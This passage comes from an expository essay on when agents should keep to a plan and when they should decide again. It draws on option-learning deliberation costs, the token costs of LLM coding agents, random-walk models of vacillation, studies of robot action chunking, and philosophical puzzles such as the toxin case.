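The cost η also acts as a margin. Without it, learning makes an option more likely to end in states where Q(s, o) − V(s) is negative, which is the condition for leaving in the interruption theorem. With it, learning makes the option more likely to end only where Q(s, o) − V(s) + η is negative, meaning that the option is worse than a fresh choice by more than η. This is the same threshold as before, with V(s) − Q(s, o) as the gain and η as the cost.

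Without the charge, the options soon began ending at every step. This is roughly what one would expect, because an agent that nearly always picks the best available option loses little by choosing again, so nothing in the learning process favours options that last. In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid while avoiding enemies, an agent trained with the charge kept to one option for long stretches and changed mainly at intersections.

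The deliberation cost also affected the scores. Harb and colleagues tried nine settings, varying the size of η and whether the agent considered later costs or only the next one.

| | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| η = 0.02, next charge only | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Best of the nine settings | 880 | 8,700 | 430 | 20,100 |
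| Worst of the nine settings | 285 | 700 | 182 | 0 |

Of the 36 scores with a penalty for deciding again, 27 are higher than the same game's score without one. One penalty setting raised the score in all four games, nearly eightfold in Hero, but another setting scored zero in Hero. Harb and colleagues report only one score for each setting in each game and don't report how much scores would vary between runs, so anyone who picks the best setting afterwards is likely to overestimate the benefit.

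Saved computation can't explain why the charge raised scores, because the score counts only points in the game, and the game waits while the agent computes. A perfect player would gain nothing from the charge and might lose points, because it would sometimes stay with an inferior option to avoid the charge. So the charge must have compensated for some fault in the agents' learning. Harb and colleagues suggest that the margin may correct for errors or uncertainty in the estimated values. They also hoped that longer options would help agents learn faster. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but neither depends on saving computation, so either benefit would remain if computation were free.

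### Charging for what the agent would give up

A fixed charge discourages stopping just as much when the current option is nearly useless as when it is excellent. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace it with a charge that depends on what the agent would give up by stopping. The target for the charge is

max { 0, Q(s, o) − Q(s, o′) },

where o is the current option and o′ is the best of the others. If the current option is worth 10 and the next best 8, stopping costs 2. If the current option is worth 8 and another is worth 10, stopping costs nothing. The agent learns to predict this target separately from the rest of its task, because an agent that could adjust the charge to maximise its own return would simply set it to zero.

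Ammoura and colleagues first tested the method in a grid of four rooms, with ten runs for each method. After training, their agent took 19.1 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 26.6 for an agent with no penalty and 30.2 for one with the better of two fixed penalties. The agent that kept its options longest did worst, taking 68.7 steps. It used a rival method whose penalty depends on how long the option has lasted, and its options lasted 27 steps on average, compared with 3 for the new method.

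In a second task, the agent steered a ball around obstacles, and after 250 episodes the goal moved. Over the next ten episodes, the new method reached the goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed charge and 15% for the charge based on duration. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27, 38 and 27 percentage points respectively. When the obstacles changed instead of the goal, the success rates were 100%, 87% and 74%, in the same order.

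Although this charge descends from Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost, it no longer represents the computation that deliberating takes. The agent must compare its current option with the others before it can compute the target, so it has already reconsidered by the time the charge applies. An agent that had accurate values and always chose the best option would behave the same way with or without the charge. It would carry on exactly when carrying on was best, which is all the stability that the interim-report view allows. The benefits must again come from how the charge helps imperfect agents learn. The method also needs fairly good estimates, since the charge will keep an agent on the wrong option if the agent ranks its options wrongly.

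### What deciding again costs in 2026

None of these experiments measured the cost of deciding again for a present-day AI system. An agent such as Codex CLI decides again each time it sends the model the history of its task. Providers charge much less for history they have cached, meaning they have stored the results of processing it. But the user still pays for a token in the prompt again at every later turn, as *Context Has a Price* (2026) points out.

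*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that software agents read 260 cached tokens for every token they generated. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reported that as the history grew longer, re-reading it rose from 13% to 53% of the total cost in one set of agent records and from 30% to 73% in another.

An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, might take 300 actions to complete a coding task. If it started with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each action added 200 tokens written by the model and 400 returned by tools, the history would reach 200,000 tokens by the end. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the model's prices per million tokens as $4 for ordinary input, $20 for output, $5 for writing input to the cache and $0.20 for reading it back.

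The agent can query the model after every action, or query it for ten actions at a time and carry them all out before the next query. It can also query after every action and have the model write a 500-token comparison of its alternatives each time.

| | Re-reading | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per query | $6.54 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $8.74 |
| Ten actions per query | $0.60 | $0.97 | $1.20 | $2.77 |
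| One action per query, with a comparison | $11.00 | $1.74 | $4.20 | $16.94 |

(These figures assume that no pause between queries outlasts the five minutes for which the cache is valid. Without caching, 300 queries with one action each would cost about $133.)

Querying after every action costs $5.97 more than querying after every ten, and gives the agent 270 more opportunities to change course, at about 2.2 cents each. If one opportunity in a hundred leads to a change, the average change has to be worth more than $2.20 to justify the expense. In most programming work, avoiding a mistake is probably worth more than that, so the agent should query after every action. In bulk work, such as sorting millions of messages, avoiding one may not be worth that much.

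The written comparisons nearly double the bill. More than half of the extra $8.20 pays for re-reading old comparisons, which the agent could avoid by deleting each one after use. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) reports a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Re-deliberation is cheap for these agents, at a few cents per decision. But re-reading makes up three quarters of the bill in the first row of the table, and a plan that lets the agent take several actions per query still saves most of that cost.

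### When the world does not wait

Deciding again also takes time, which users can pay to shorten but not eliminate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. A coding agent can usually wait, because the files it is working on stay as they are, but a robot often can't. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this coupling to real time among five constraints on agents that act in the physical world. In the paper's formal model, an action is feasible only if the robot can carry it out within the time available at that step.

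Suppose a robot arm needs a new command 50 times a second and its model takes a tenth of a second to choose. The arm needs five commands while the model is still computing, so it must either stop or continue with actions it chose earlier. Many robot policies therefore output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot may carry out before deciding again.

Real-Time Chunking, introduced by Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine in 2025, lets a robot compute its next chunk of actions while carrying out the current one. The method fixes the actions that the robot will perform before the computation finishes, and generates the rest of the new chunk to follow from them. The robot no longer has to pause to compute, but its new decision is based on sensor readings from a tenth of a second earlier.

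In the example, the delay commits the robot to five actions, however little money the computation costs. If the model took 20 milliseconds, the robot would be committed to only one action. With no delay, it could reconsider each action until the moment it performed it.

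## Ties and errors: why deciding afresh can mean going back and forth

A robot that could decide again without delay wouldn't necessarily act better. The case for deciding afresh assumes that one option is strictly best and that the agent's estimates are accurate. If either assumption fails, an agent that decides again at every step may vacillate, moving back and forth between courses of action and completing none of them efficiently. An intention prevents this by keeping the agent to its first choice. Better deliberation may also prevent it, depending on why the agent keeps changing course.

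### Two equal goals

Suppose an agent stands midway between two equally good goals, one ten steps to its left and the other ten steps to its right. If it tosses a coin once and keeps to the result, it arrives after 10 steps. If it tosses the coin again before every step, it takes 100 steps on average.

The figure of 100 comes from the square of the agent's distance from its starting point. From distance x, the next step leads to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1. Each step adds 1 to the square on average, and the agent arrives when the square reaches 100, so it takes 100 steps on average. An average of 45 steps lead away from the goal it finally reaches, and another 45 make up for them.

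A coin toss already takes almost no effort, so making deliberation easier won't shorten this walk. But a perfect deliberator that cared about arriving soon would toss the coin only once. After one step to the right, the right-hand goal is nine steps away and the left-hand goal eleven, so the Bellman equation now assigns a higher value to going right. The agent goes straight there, whether or not it remembers its first choice. An agent that didn't care how long it took would still be indifferent after the first step, but the 90 extra steps would be no loss to it. An exact tie therefore does no harm to an agent that values everything accurately.

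The harm comes when the agent does mind the delay but small differences in distance don't settle its choice. Suppose it keeps tossing the coin until one goal is a certain number of steps closer than the other, then heads for that goal.

| Difference in distance that settles the choice | Average length of the walk |
|---|---|
| 2 steps | 10 steps |
| 6 steps | 16 steps |
| 10 steps | 30 steps |
| 20 steps | 100 steps |

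(If the choice is settled k steps from the starting point, the agent takes k² steps on average to get that far and 10 − k more to finish.)

More accurate deliberation would help an agent that couldn't see the small differences, but not one whose goals were incomparable, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't exactly equal. Bratman (2017) points out in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that two incomparable options can remain incomparable even when one gains an extra advantage. Such an agent could agree that a shorter walk is preferable and still find that being two steps closer to one goal doesn't make that goal the better choice.

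An agent can avoid going back and forth without an intention if it has a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as "if in doubt, go right". The rule must favour the same goal every time, so "take whichever goal comes first in the list" fails if the program lists the goals in a different order at each step. Keeping to the goal it chose first works for any pair of goals and requires only a record of that choice.

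### Is it a mistake to switch between equals?

Bratman's rule against dropping an intention whose grounds still seem adequate forbids switching even to an equally good alternative. Bratman discusses such a switch using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. The young man finds the two options incomparable. He decides to stay, then later reconsiders and decides to fight. Bratman accepts that the young man governs himself when he makes each decision, because each reflects something he values. But in Bratman's view the young man governs himself less well *over time*, because his second decision breaks the connection between his earlier plan and what he goes on to do.

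Bratman considers two arguments for this verdict. The first is that intentions have the function of settling questions, so the young man's intention to stay should have settled this one. Bratman finds the argument inconclusive because someone could reply that intentions settle questions only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, and the young man never thought so.

The second argument compares one person acting over time with several people acting together. People acting together rely on each other's intentions, and each fits the details of their own plan to the plans of the others. Similarly, someone who decides in the morning how she will answer questions at an evening interview counts on her later self to carry out the plan, and in the evening she fills in the details to suit what she decided earlier. She can't influence her earlier self, but the generations who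 build a cathedral can't influence their predecessors either. Switching for no reason breaks up this partnership, though not always completely. For example, a law student who moves from criminal law to tort law keeps her larger plan of earning a law degree.

This gives the young man a reason to stay only if he cares about governing his life over time. Bratman argues that self-governing planners normally do, and that this is more worth caring about than tidiness. Even so, the extra reason may be too weak to make staying the better option.

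Ferrero replies that no single switch of this kind is irrational. Many ties end once the agent begins to act, as the walker's does when the first step brings one goal closer, and the agent then needs no special rule to stay on course. In other cases, the options remain tied even after the agent has acted. Switching may be harder by then, but the agent has already taken that into account in judging the options tied. Staying on course only because of the effort already spent would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Ferrero accepts that an agent with a *habit* of switching may waste much time and effort, and that this could justify a general policy of sticking to one's choices, with some exceptions. But the policy would be justified by its overall benefits, so a single departure from it need not be irrational.

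The walker's figures fit this reply. Turning round once, after the first step, lengthens the journey from 10 steps to 12, whereas obeying the coin throughout adds 90 steps on average. The policy has to be fairly firm because an agent that considers each reversal separately expects to lose only a couple of steps each time, and it can lose 90 this way without making any decision that looks bad.

Even if deliberation took no effort, only part of the waste that Ferrero describes would disappear. An agent that switches often wastes both thought and action, and the walker's 90 extra steps are all action. A designer therefore has a practical reason to make an agent stick to its choices between equally good options, whichever philosopher is right about whether switching just once is a mistake.

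### Judgments that are sometimes wrong

Now suppose the right-hand goal is better, but each of the agent's judgments favours it only 60% of the time. If the agent judges once and keeps to the result, it takes 10 steps and reaches the better goal 60% of the time. If it judges again before every step, it takes about 48 steps but reaches the better goal about 98% of the time.

When each step goes right with probability p and left with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of reaching the right-hand goal first is

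1 / (1 + (q/p)¹⁰),

which is 0.983 when p is 0.6. So the agent finishes, on average, 0.983 × 10 − 0.017 × 10 = 9.66 steps to the right of where it started. It gains p − q = 0.2 steps with each move, so it needs 9.66 / 0.2 ≈ 48 moves.

Unlike the coin-tosser, this agent becomes more accurate by going back and forth. Its position shows how many more of its judgments have favored one goal than the other, and it stops only when one goal is ten judgments ahead. Compared with keeping to its first judgment, it takes 38 more steps and is 38 percentage points more accurate. The extra steps are worthwhile if reaching the better goal is worth more than 100 steps of effort.

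If judging takes no time, however, the agent can make 101 judgments before each step and follow the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so the agent arrives after about 10.4 steps and almost never at the wrong goal. If it kept to its first majority decision, it would save less than half a step but would reach the wrong goal 2% of the time. Instant deliberation therefore removes this reason for commitment when errors are independent.

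Taking the majority of many judgments doesn't help when they share the same error. Suppose the agent judges from a camera image and glare sometimes misleads it. If the glare changes from step to step but affects all 101 judgments at any one step, the majority is no more reliable than a single judgment, and the agent again takes 48 steps. If the same glare lasts for the whole journey, all the judgments agree. The agent then walks straight to one of the goals, which is the wrong one 40% of the time, just as it would if it kept to its first decision.

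| How the agent decides | Average steps | Reaches the better goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its first judgment | 10 | 60% |
| Judges once before each step | 48 | 98% |
| Majority of 101, independent errors | 10.4 | Almost 100% |
| Majority of 101, one shared error per step | 48 | 98% |
| Majority of 101, one shared error throughout | 10 | 60% |

Judgments can also share some of their errors. If something misleads every judgment on three steps out of ten, the agent can be right on at most 70% of its moves, however many judgments it combines, and it needs about 25 steps at best. A hundred answers from one language model to one prompt probably share errors in this way, because they all depend on the same training and the same prompt.

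Close calls also remain difficult. If each judgment favours the better goal only 51% of the time, a majority vote of 101 judgments is right about 58% of the time, and the walk still takes about 58 steps. Ten thousand independent judgments per step would nearly eliminate the wandering, but no number of them would settle an exact tie. A margin like the one in option learning would prevent the wandering in both cases.

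### Language models that plan too often

*Learning When to Plan* includes this kind of loss in a formula for what it costs an agent to make a new plan:

C(plan) = C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise).

The terms cover the text that the model writes, the delay while it writes, and instability, which includes retracing one's steps and swinging between subgoals. The paper models instability as

C(noise) = k × f × (1 − Q),

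where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. The agent should plan again only if the expected gain exceeds the total cost.

If computation were free and instantaneous, only the third term would be left. With k = 1 and Q = 0.8, it would be 0.2 for an agent that planned at every step and 0.05 for one that planned at every fourth step. With perfect plans it would be zero, yet an agent with a perfect plan for each of two equally good routes could still lose by switching between them. The formula therefore covers errors but not ties. The researchers never calculate the third term, but look for signs of it in how agents behave.

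The experiments used two games that wait while the agent thinks, so delay had no effect. In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. In the other game, the player looks for a target in a network of points and can see only the nearby part of it. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, played under instructions never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at regular intervals of two, four, eight or more steps. It played 100 games with different random seeds under each set of instructions.

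In both games, the model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In Crafter it scored 0.343 without plans, 0.379 with a new plan every four steps, and 0.349 with a new plan at every step. Planning at every step scored almost the same as never planning but produced 69 times as much text.

In the network game, the researchers counted how often the model returned to the point it had been at two steps before. The version that planned at every step did this most, and it succeeded less often than versions that planned less frequently. The version that never planned also went back often. Having a plan apparently made the model go back less, as long as it didn't keep replacing the plan. It could see its latest plan whenever it wrote a new one, so seeing an earlier decision was not enough to make the model stick to it.

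An agent that returns to an earlier point may be wavering, or it may be correctly backing out of a dead end. The researchers also mention other possible reasons for the lower scores, such as excessive reasoning and longer texts that draw the model's attention away from what matters. The experiment provides stronger evidence that constant planning lowered the scores than it does for any explanation of why.

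Two other models gave similar but less regular results. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model and the newest tested, also did markedly worse there when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. In the network game it did best with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the game was too easy to need more. Much stronger models have appeared since. If they make better plans, the formula predicts that they lose less by planning often, but they could still switch between equally good plans.

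The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70B model had made a new plan every two to twelve steps, and then used reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained other versions on the same games with the plans removed, or skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning.

| Training | Never plans | Plans when it chooses |
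|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Practice only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then practice | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The best of these agents slightly outscored the best version of the 70B model while writing 85% less text. With practice, the agent planned less often, wrote shorter plans and followed each one for longer. The researchers had initially penalised frequent planning, but they dropped the penalty because agents often stopped planning altogether. So the agent learned to keep its plans for longer because this helped it in the game, not because it saved computation.

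The agent still abandoned most of its plans. According to GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers used as a judge, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to replace another 41%. After imitation alone, the figures were 16% and 35%. In a separate experiment, the researchers penalized trained agents for each token of a plan. The agents planned less, but their scores hardly changed. Perhaps a practised agent no longer has to write out a plan to stay on course.

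Learning to keep to a plan also let people direct the trained agent by writing plans for it. With instructions such as to look for iron in the east and to place a furnace near the crafting table, a person guided it to a diamond, which completes the game, after about 20 attempts. The agent never managed this alone. Versions that hadn't practised through reinforcement learning followed people's plans less reliably.

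### Consistency and reactivity in robots

Robots that learn by imitating people often face ties, because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reach round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that has learned both routes and picks one at random for each movement may start left and then switch to the right. An action chunk, a sequence of movements that all come from a single prediction, avoids this. But a robot that finishes the chunk before it looks again is slow to react when something goes wrong. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Ibn Hamid and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a trade-off between consistency and reactivity.

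They also found that a chunk of actions can make up for missing memory. In a simple simulation, a demonstrator walks along a line and always pauses for five steps in the middle. A policy that sees only its current position can't tell how long it has paused. A policy that carried out ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses perfectly when nothing disturbed it. Five actions at a time worked best when forward moves failed 20% of the time, and deciding at every step came closest to the demonstrator when they failed 40% of the time. A designer could also supply the missing memory by recording in the state how long the agent has waited.

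The same pattern appeared in a harder task, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The table gives success rates under increasing random disturbance. Its last column is for Bidirectional Decoding, the method Liu and colleagues propose. With this method, the agent generates several possible chunks at every step. It favours chunks that are close to the one it chose a step earlier and that look more like the output of a well-trained policy than of a poorly trained one.

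| Disturbance | Whole chunks | New decision at every step | Bidirectional Decoding at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| Moderate | 26.9% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| Strong | 13.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

Deciding at every step did worse than carrying out whole chunks when nothing disturbed the task, and better when something did. Linking each decision to the previous one helped in all three conditions, but without disturbance it still did worse than carrying out whole chunks.

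*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger contrast. In a simulated task in which a robot fits a leg to a table, one policy succeeded 50.2% of the time when it carried out eight actions before deciding again, and never when it decided at every step. Weng and colleagues then had the robot predict a new chunk at every step, keep the last eight predictions, and use a small additional network to choose which of them to follow. This raised the success rate to 74.4%. Unlike the original policy, the network had practised the task with rewards for success, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

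In 800 successful attempts, the network tended to choose fresh predictions while the robot was gripping or inserting the leg, and older ones while it was carrying the leg. Weng and colleagues also tried penalising the network for departing from the chunk it was following. A small penalty raised the success rate from 68.1% to 74.4%, but a penalty five times larger lowered it to 67.5%.

Random choices between equally good movements can't explain why deciding at every step failed completely in this task, because the policy was deterministic and always gave the same output for the same observation. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, describe another way frequent decisions can fail. They studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements, in tasks such as picking cubes from a conveyor belt. One version hardly moved during the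 first few actions of each chunk. If it decided again too soon, it saw almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start, and never got past it.

This is a shared error, since each new decision repeats the last one's mistake. Unlike with the glare that lasts for the whole journey, commitment helps here, because the mistake affects only the beginning of each chunk and the robot can get past it by carrying on. This version of π0.5 did best when it carried out 15 actions before deciding again, succeeding in 66.7% of trials. A version from earlier in training did best with only 5 actions, succeeding in 71.1%.

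### Fast decisions that still need the last one

If chunks were mainly a way to cope with slow computation, a fast enough model could do without them. In *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control*, Vaaler, Job and colleagues (2026) compared a model that generates a sequence of movements in one pass through its network with a standard model that takes ten. They used twelve simulated tasks. The simulations paused while the models computed, so neither model gained from being faster.

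Each model carried out eight actions at a time, decided at every step, or decided at every step but started each prediction from the previous one. In the third arrangement, the program first added random noise to the previous prediction, with more noise for movements further in the future. The next movement therefore stayed close to what the robot had already planned, while later ones could change more freely. The table gives average scores out of a maximum of 1.

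| Model | Eight actions at a time | Every step | Every step, from the previous prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten passes | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Fast, one pass | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Without a link to its previous prediction, the fast model did poorly even when it used chunks, because its predictions were less accurate as well as inconsistent. The link improved both models, and the fast one much more, though the linked versions were also trained differently, which may account for part of the difference. When Vaaler and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every movement in the old sequence, the fast model averaged only 0.66, so it mattered how firmly the robot kept to each part of its earlier plan.

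The standard model's results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Deciding at every step did better than chunks in seven of the twelve tasks, chunks did better in four, and one was a draw. When the robot had to push blocks into drifting target zones, the standard model scored 0.31 by deciding at every step and 0.21 with chunks. When it had to stack a block, it scored 0.43 by deciding at every step and 0.67 with chunks.

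On real robots, the fast linked model took 14 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 54 for the standard model and 79 for Real-Time Chunking, which also fits each new chunk to the previous one. The fast model pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of 20 trials, compared with 35% for both Real-Time Chunking and the standard model with chunks. But when the task was to put a lid on a box, the fast model often lined the lid up correctly and then failed to let go, as one might expect of an agent that keeps to its last decision.

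Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, separate commitment from saving effort even more clearly. Their robot computes a new chunk at every step, but if the new chunk's first action is very similar to the old chunk's next action, the robot discards the new chunk and continues with the old one. This saves no computation, but it avoids many small corrections that would make the robot's movements jerky. A second technique steers the robot away from actions better suited to its previous observation. Together, the two techniques raised the score for pushing the T-shaped block from 0.50 to 0.82 when nothing disturbed the task, but only from 0.20 to 0.26 under the strongest disturbance.

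This rule suppresses small changes and lets large ones through, so it protects against jitter better than against ties. If the robot's old prediction goes right round an obstacle and its new one goes left, the two are very different, so the robot switches. The methods of Liu and Vaaler and their colleagues, which favour options close to the previous choice, are better suited to ties.

### When to decide again

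Several of these studies suggest that *when* a robot decides again matters more than how often. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a robot model on 50 simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each. The model succeeded 91.68% of the time when it decided again every 24 steps and 91.62% of the time when it did so every 12 steps, though the shorter interval required nearly twice as many decisions.

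Ye and colleagues then added a small network that estimates how far the rest of the current chunk would advance the task. If progress would be too slow, the robot drops the chunk and decides again. Success rose to 92.86%, with only about a fifth more decisions than in the 24-step version. The gain was small on average but large in some difficult tasks. The robot succeeded in opening a microwave oven 83% of the time with the progress check, compared with 53% when it decided every 24 steps and 51% when it decided every 12.

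A robot can also decide again at the wrong times. Li and colleagues tried a method that samples several possible chunks and decides again sooner when they disagree. It never did better than the best fixed interval, partly because generating the extra samples took time, which faster computing would reduce. But the samples also disagree when several actions are equally good, and a new image doesn't help the robot choose between them. When the samples agree, the robot carries on, even if the object is about to move out of reach.

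## Relying on one's own later choices when preferences may change

A robot can choose its next movement without knowing what it will want next month. Many other choices are worth making only if the agent takes a further step later, so it needs to know whether it will take that step.

Suppose the traveller, home again, is considering a trip next month that would be worth $500 to her. A non-refundable ticket costs $200 today, and by next month the fare will have risen above $500. If she buys the ticket and goes, she gains $300. If she buys it and backs out, she loses $200. Where b is the chance that she backs out, her expected gain is

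(1 − b) × 300 − b × 200 = 300 − 500b,

so buying pays only if b is below 0.6.

An intention to go would help her estimate b, because people usually carry out their intentions. But if her deliberation is free and her preferences are stable, she can estimate b without an intention, by predicting today what she will decide next month. Once she has the ticket, going will be worth $500 and staying at home nothing, so she will go unless something prevents her. If the only risk is a 10% chance of illness, b is 0.1 and her expected gain is $250.

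### What buying the ticket changes

Buying the ticket also affects the choice she is predicting. Suppose instead that the fare stays at $200 all month and a friend later invites her to spend the same weekend on something worth $350 to her. If she has no ticket, the trip is worth $500 − $200 = $300, so she accepts the invitation. If she already has one, going costs nothing more, so she compares $500 with $350 and travels. She would do the same if she had forgotten deciding to go and found the ticket in a drawer.

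She ignores the $200, which is gone either way, and considers only that the rest of the trip is now free, so she isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy. The ticket has only made her later choice easier to predict. It hasn't made her better off, since without it she would have ended the weekend with $350 instead of $300.

A refund would distinguish this effect from commitment. Suppose the airline offers her the full $200 back on the morning of the flight. Staying is then worth $200 + $350 = $550, so an agent that responds only to switching costs takes the money and stays. If she travels anyway because she had decided to, her earlier decision influences her directly.

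Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, draws a similar line. An agent who relies on her preparations being hard to undo manages her later self much as she would with a precommitment, an arrangement made in advance to force or induce a later choice. The incentive to follow through remains even if the original decision was a mistake, whereas she can revoke a decision as soon as she changes her mind. On Ferrero's account, she may rely on a decision only as far as she has reason to believe she would reach the same conclusion again, and a change of preferences removes that reason.

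### The morning of the flight

Suppose the flight leaves at six in the morning. The traveller knows that when the alarm rings she will value the trip at $100 and staying in bed at $150. Before and after that morning, she values the trip at $500 and staying in bed at nothing. She can pay $50 in advance for a driver who will not leave without her.

Philosophers and economists distinguish several ways of dealing with a change in preferences. A *myopic* agent, also called naive, makes the plan that looks best now and overlooks that she will revise it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts her revisions and chooses the best plan that she will actually carry out. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even though she would choose differently if she considered only her preferences when she acts.

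| Type of agent | What she does | Gain, by her preferences when she buys |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Buys the ticket, then stays in bed | −$200 |
| Sophisticated, no driver available | Doesn't buy the ticket | $0 |
| Sophisticated, driver available | Buys the ticket, hires the driver and goes | $250 |
| Resolute | Buys the ticket and goes | $300 |

Of the first two types, only the sophisticated agent predicts her own later actions correctly, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out. That protects her from starting things she won't finish, but it can also make her give up a great deal. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) shows that in some tasks she collects only an exponentially small fraction of the best possible reward. Commitment devices such as the driver can recover some of the loss, though they have drawbacks of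 their own.

Even if the traveller can compare her options instantly and without error when the alarm rings, she will stay in bed, because she will find that staying there is better by $50. If she is making a mistake, it is in the preferences she reasons from.

Easy deliberation can even harm her. If reconsidering took more than $50 worth of effort, she would keep to her plan and catch the flight. If it takes no effort, she reconsiders, stays in bed and ends up $500 worse off by the preferences she had when she bought the ticket. On the other hand, effortless deliberation helps her foresee this a month earlier, when she can still hire the driver.

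### Where reversals come from

Changes like the traveller's can also follow from how an agent discounts later rewards. In the Bellman equation, each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 0.8 a day, and the agent can have either 60 on one day or 100 two days later. On the day of the smaller reward, the larger one is worth 100 × 0.8² = 64, so the agent prefers to wait. It also prefers this on every earlier day, because the extra delay reduces both values by the same proportion.

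Now suppose that a reward R after a delay of d days is worth R / (1 + d). Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 60 / 11 ≈ 5.5 and the larger one is worth 100 / 13 ≈ 7.7, so the agent plans to wait. On the day the smaller reward is due, they are worth 60 and 100 / 3 ≈ 33, so the agent takes the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* reports that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. One of its examples is a woman who always plans to save for retirement but always prefers one more small indulgence first.

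Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that theorists too readily assume an artificial agent would be free of such reversals, because the assumptions of rationality don't imply discounting by a constant factor. An agent that discounts differently can't count on its later self to carry out its plans. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) adds that changing an objective can introduce this problem where there was none, and describes the problem as a violation of Bellman's principle of optimality. The stock manager with the 95% requirement had a milder version of it, which a fuller description of the state removed.

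A person can also go wrong step by step while her preferences stay the same. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always seems worthwhile, but the highest settings cause agony.

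Bratman answers that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. He later adds that planners should take seriously how they will see things when the plan is complete, and the man would regret having gone on. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he doesn't need a plan. Someone who surfs the web before writing a memo only has to stop in time, not at a moment fixed beforehand. On their view, the man needs a way of deliberating that leaves him willing to pass up the best next step often enough, rather than a prior decision.

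### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case in which an agent would benefit from committing to an action even though her preferences never change. A billionaire shows the traveller a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. The rules forbid outside incentives, such as a bet that she will drink it, and tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist.

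She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. Her difficulty comes from the order of events:

1. By the afternoon, the money is either in her account or not, and drinking can't change that.
2. She will therefore have a reason not to drink and no reason to drink, so she won't.
3. At midnight she can work this out.
4. She can't intend to do something that she is confident she won't do.
5. So she doesn't have the intention at midnight, and the billionaire doesn't pay.

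Better deliberation only makes the second and third steps more certain. The argument that perfect deliberators need no plans assumed that nobody reacts to what those deliberators will do later, but the billionaire does.

In Edward McClennen's version, as Bratman reports it, a machine also tests at midnight whether she has the capacity to act on her plan, so it isn't enough to forget about tomorrow for a moment and form the intention. McClennen thinks she should form the intention and then drink. An agent that always takes the best action available gets nothing, while a resolute agent gets a million dollars and a day's illness. If being rational means following the procedure that best serves one's concerns, then drinking is rational. David Gauthier has defended a similar position.

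McClennen also argues that Bratman should agree, because Bratman counts coordination with one's later self among the benefits of stable intentions. The traveller at midnight needs to coordinate with herself in the afternoon, and a habit of sticking to plans would let her do so and make her rich.

Bratman accepts that coordination has benefits beyond saved effort, but he does not think she should drink. In the afternoon it is obvious to her that drinking will do nothing but make her ill, and he makes an exception for obvious cases. Without the exception, he thinks, she would be open to Smart's charge of rule worship.

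Bratman's attention to later regret doesn't change this verdict. The traveller who stays in bed will soon wish she had caught the flight, but once the million is in her account, she won't wish she had drunk the toxin and made herself ill. So Bratman can recommend sticking to a plan when tempted without recommending that she drink the toxin. On McClennen's view she should stick to her plan in both cases, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject the view.

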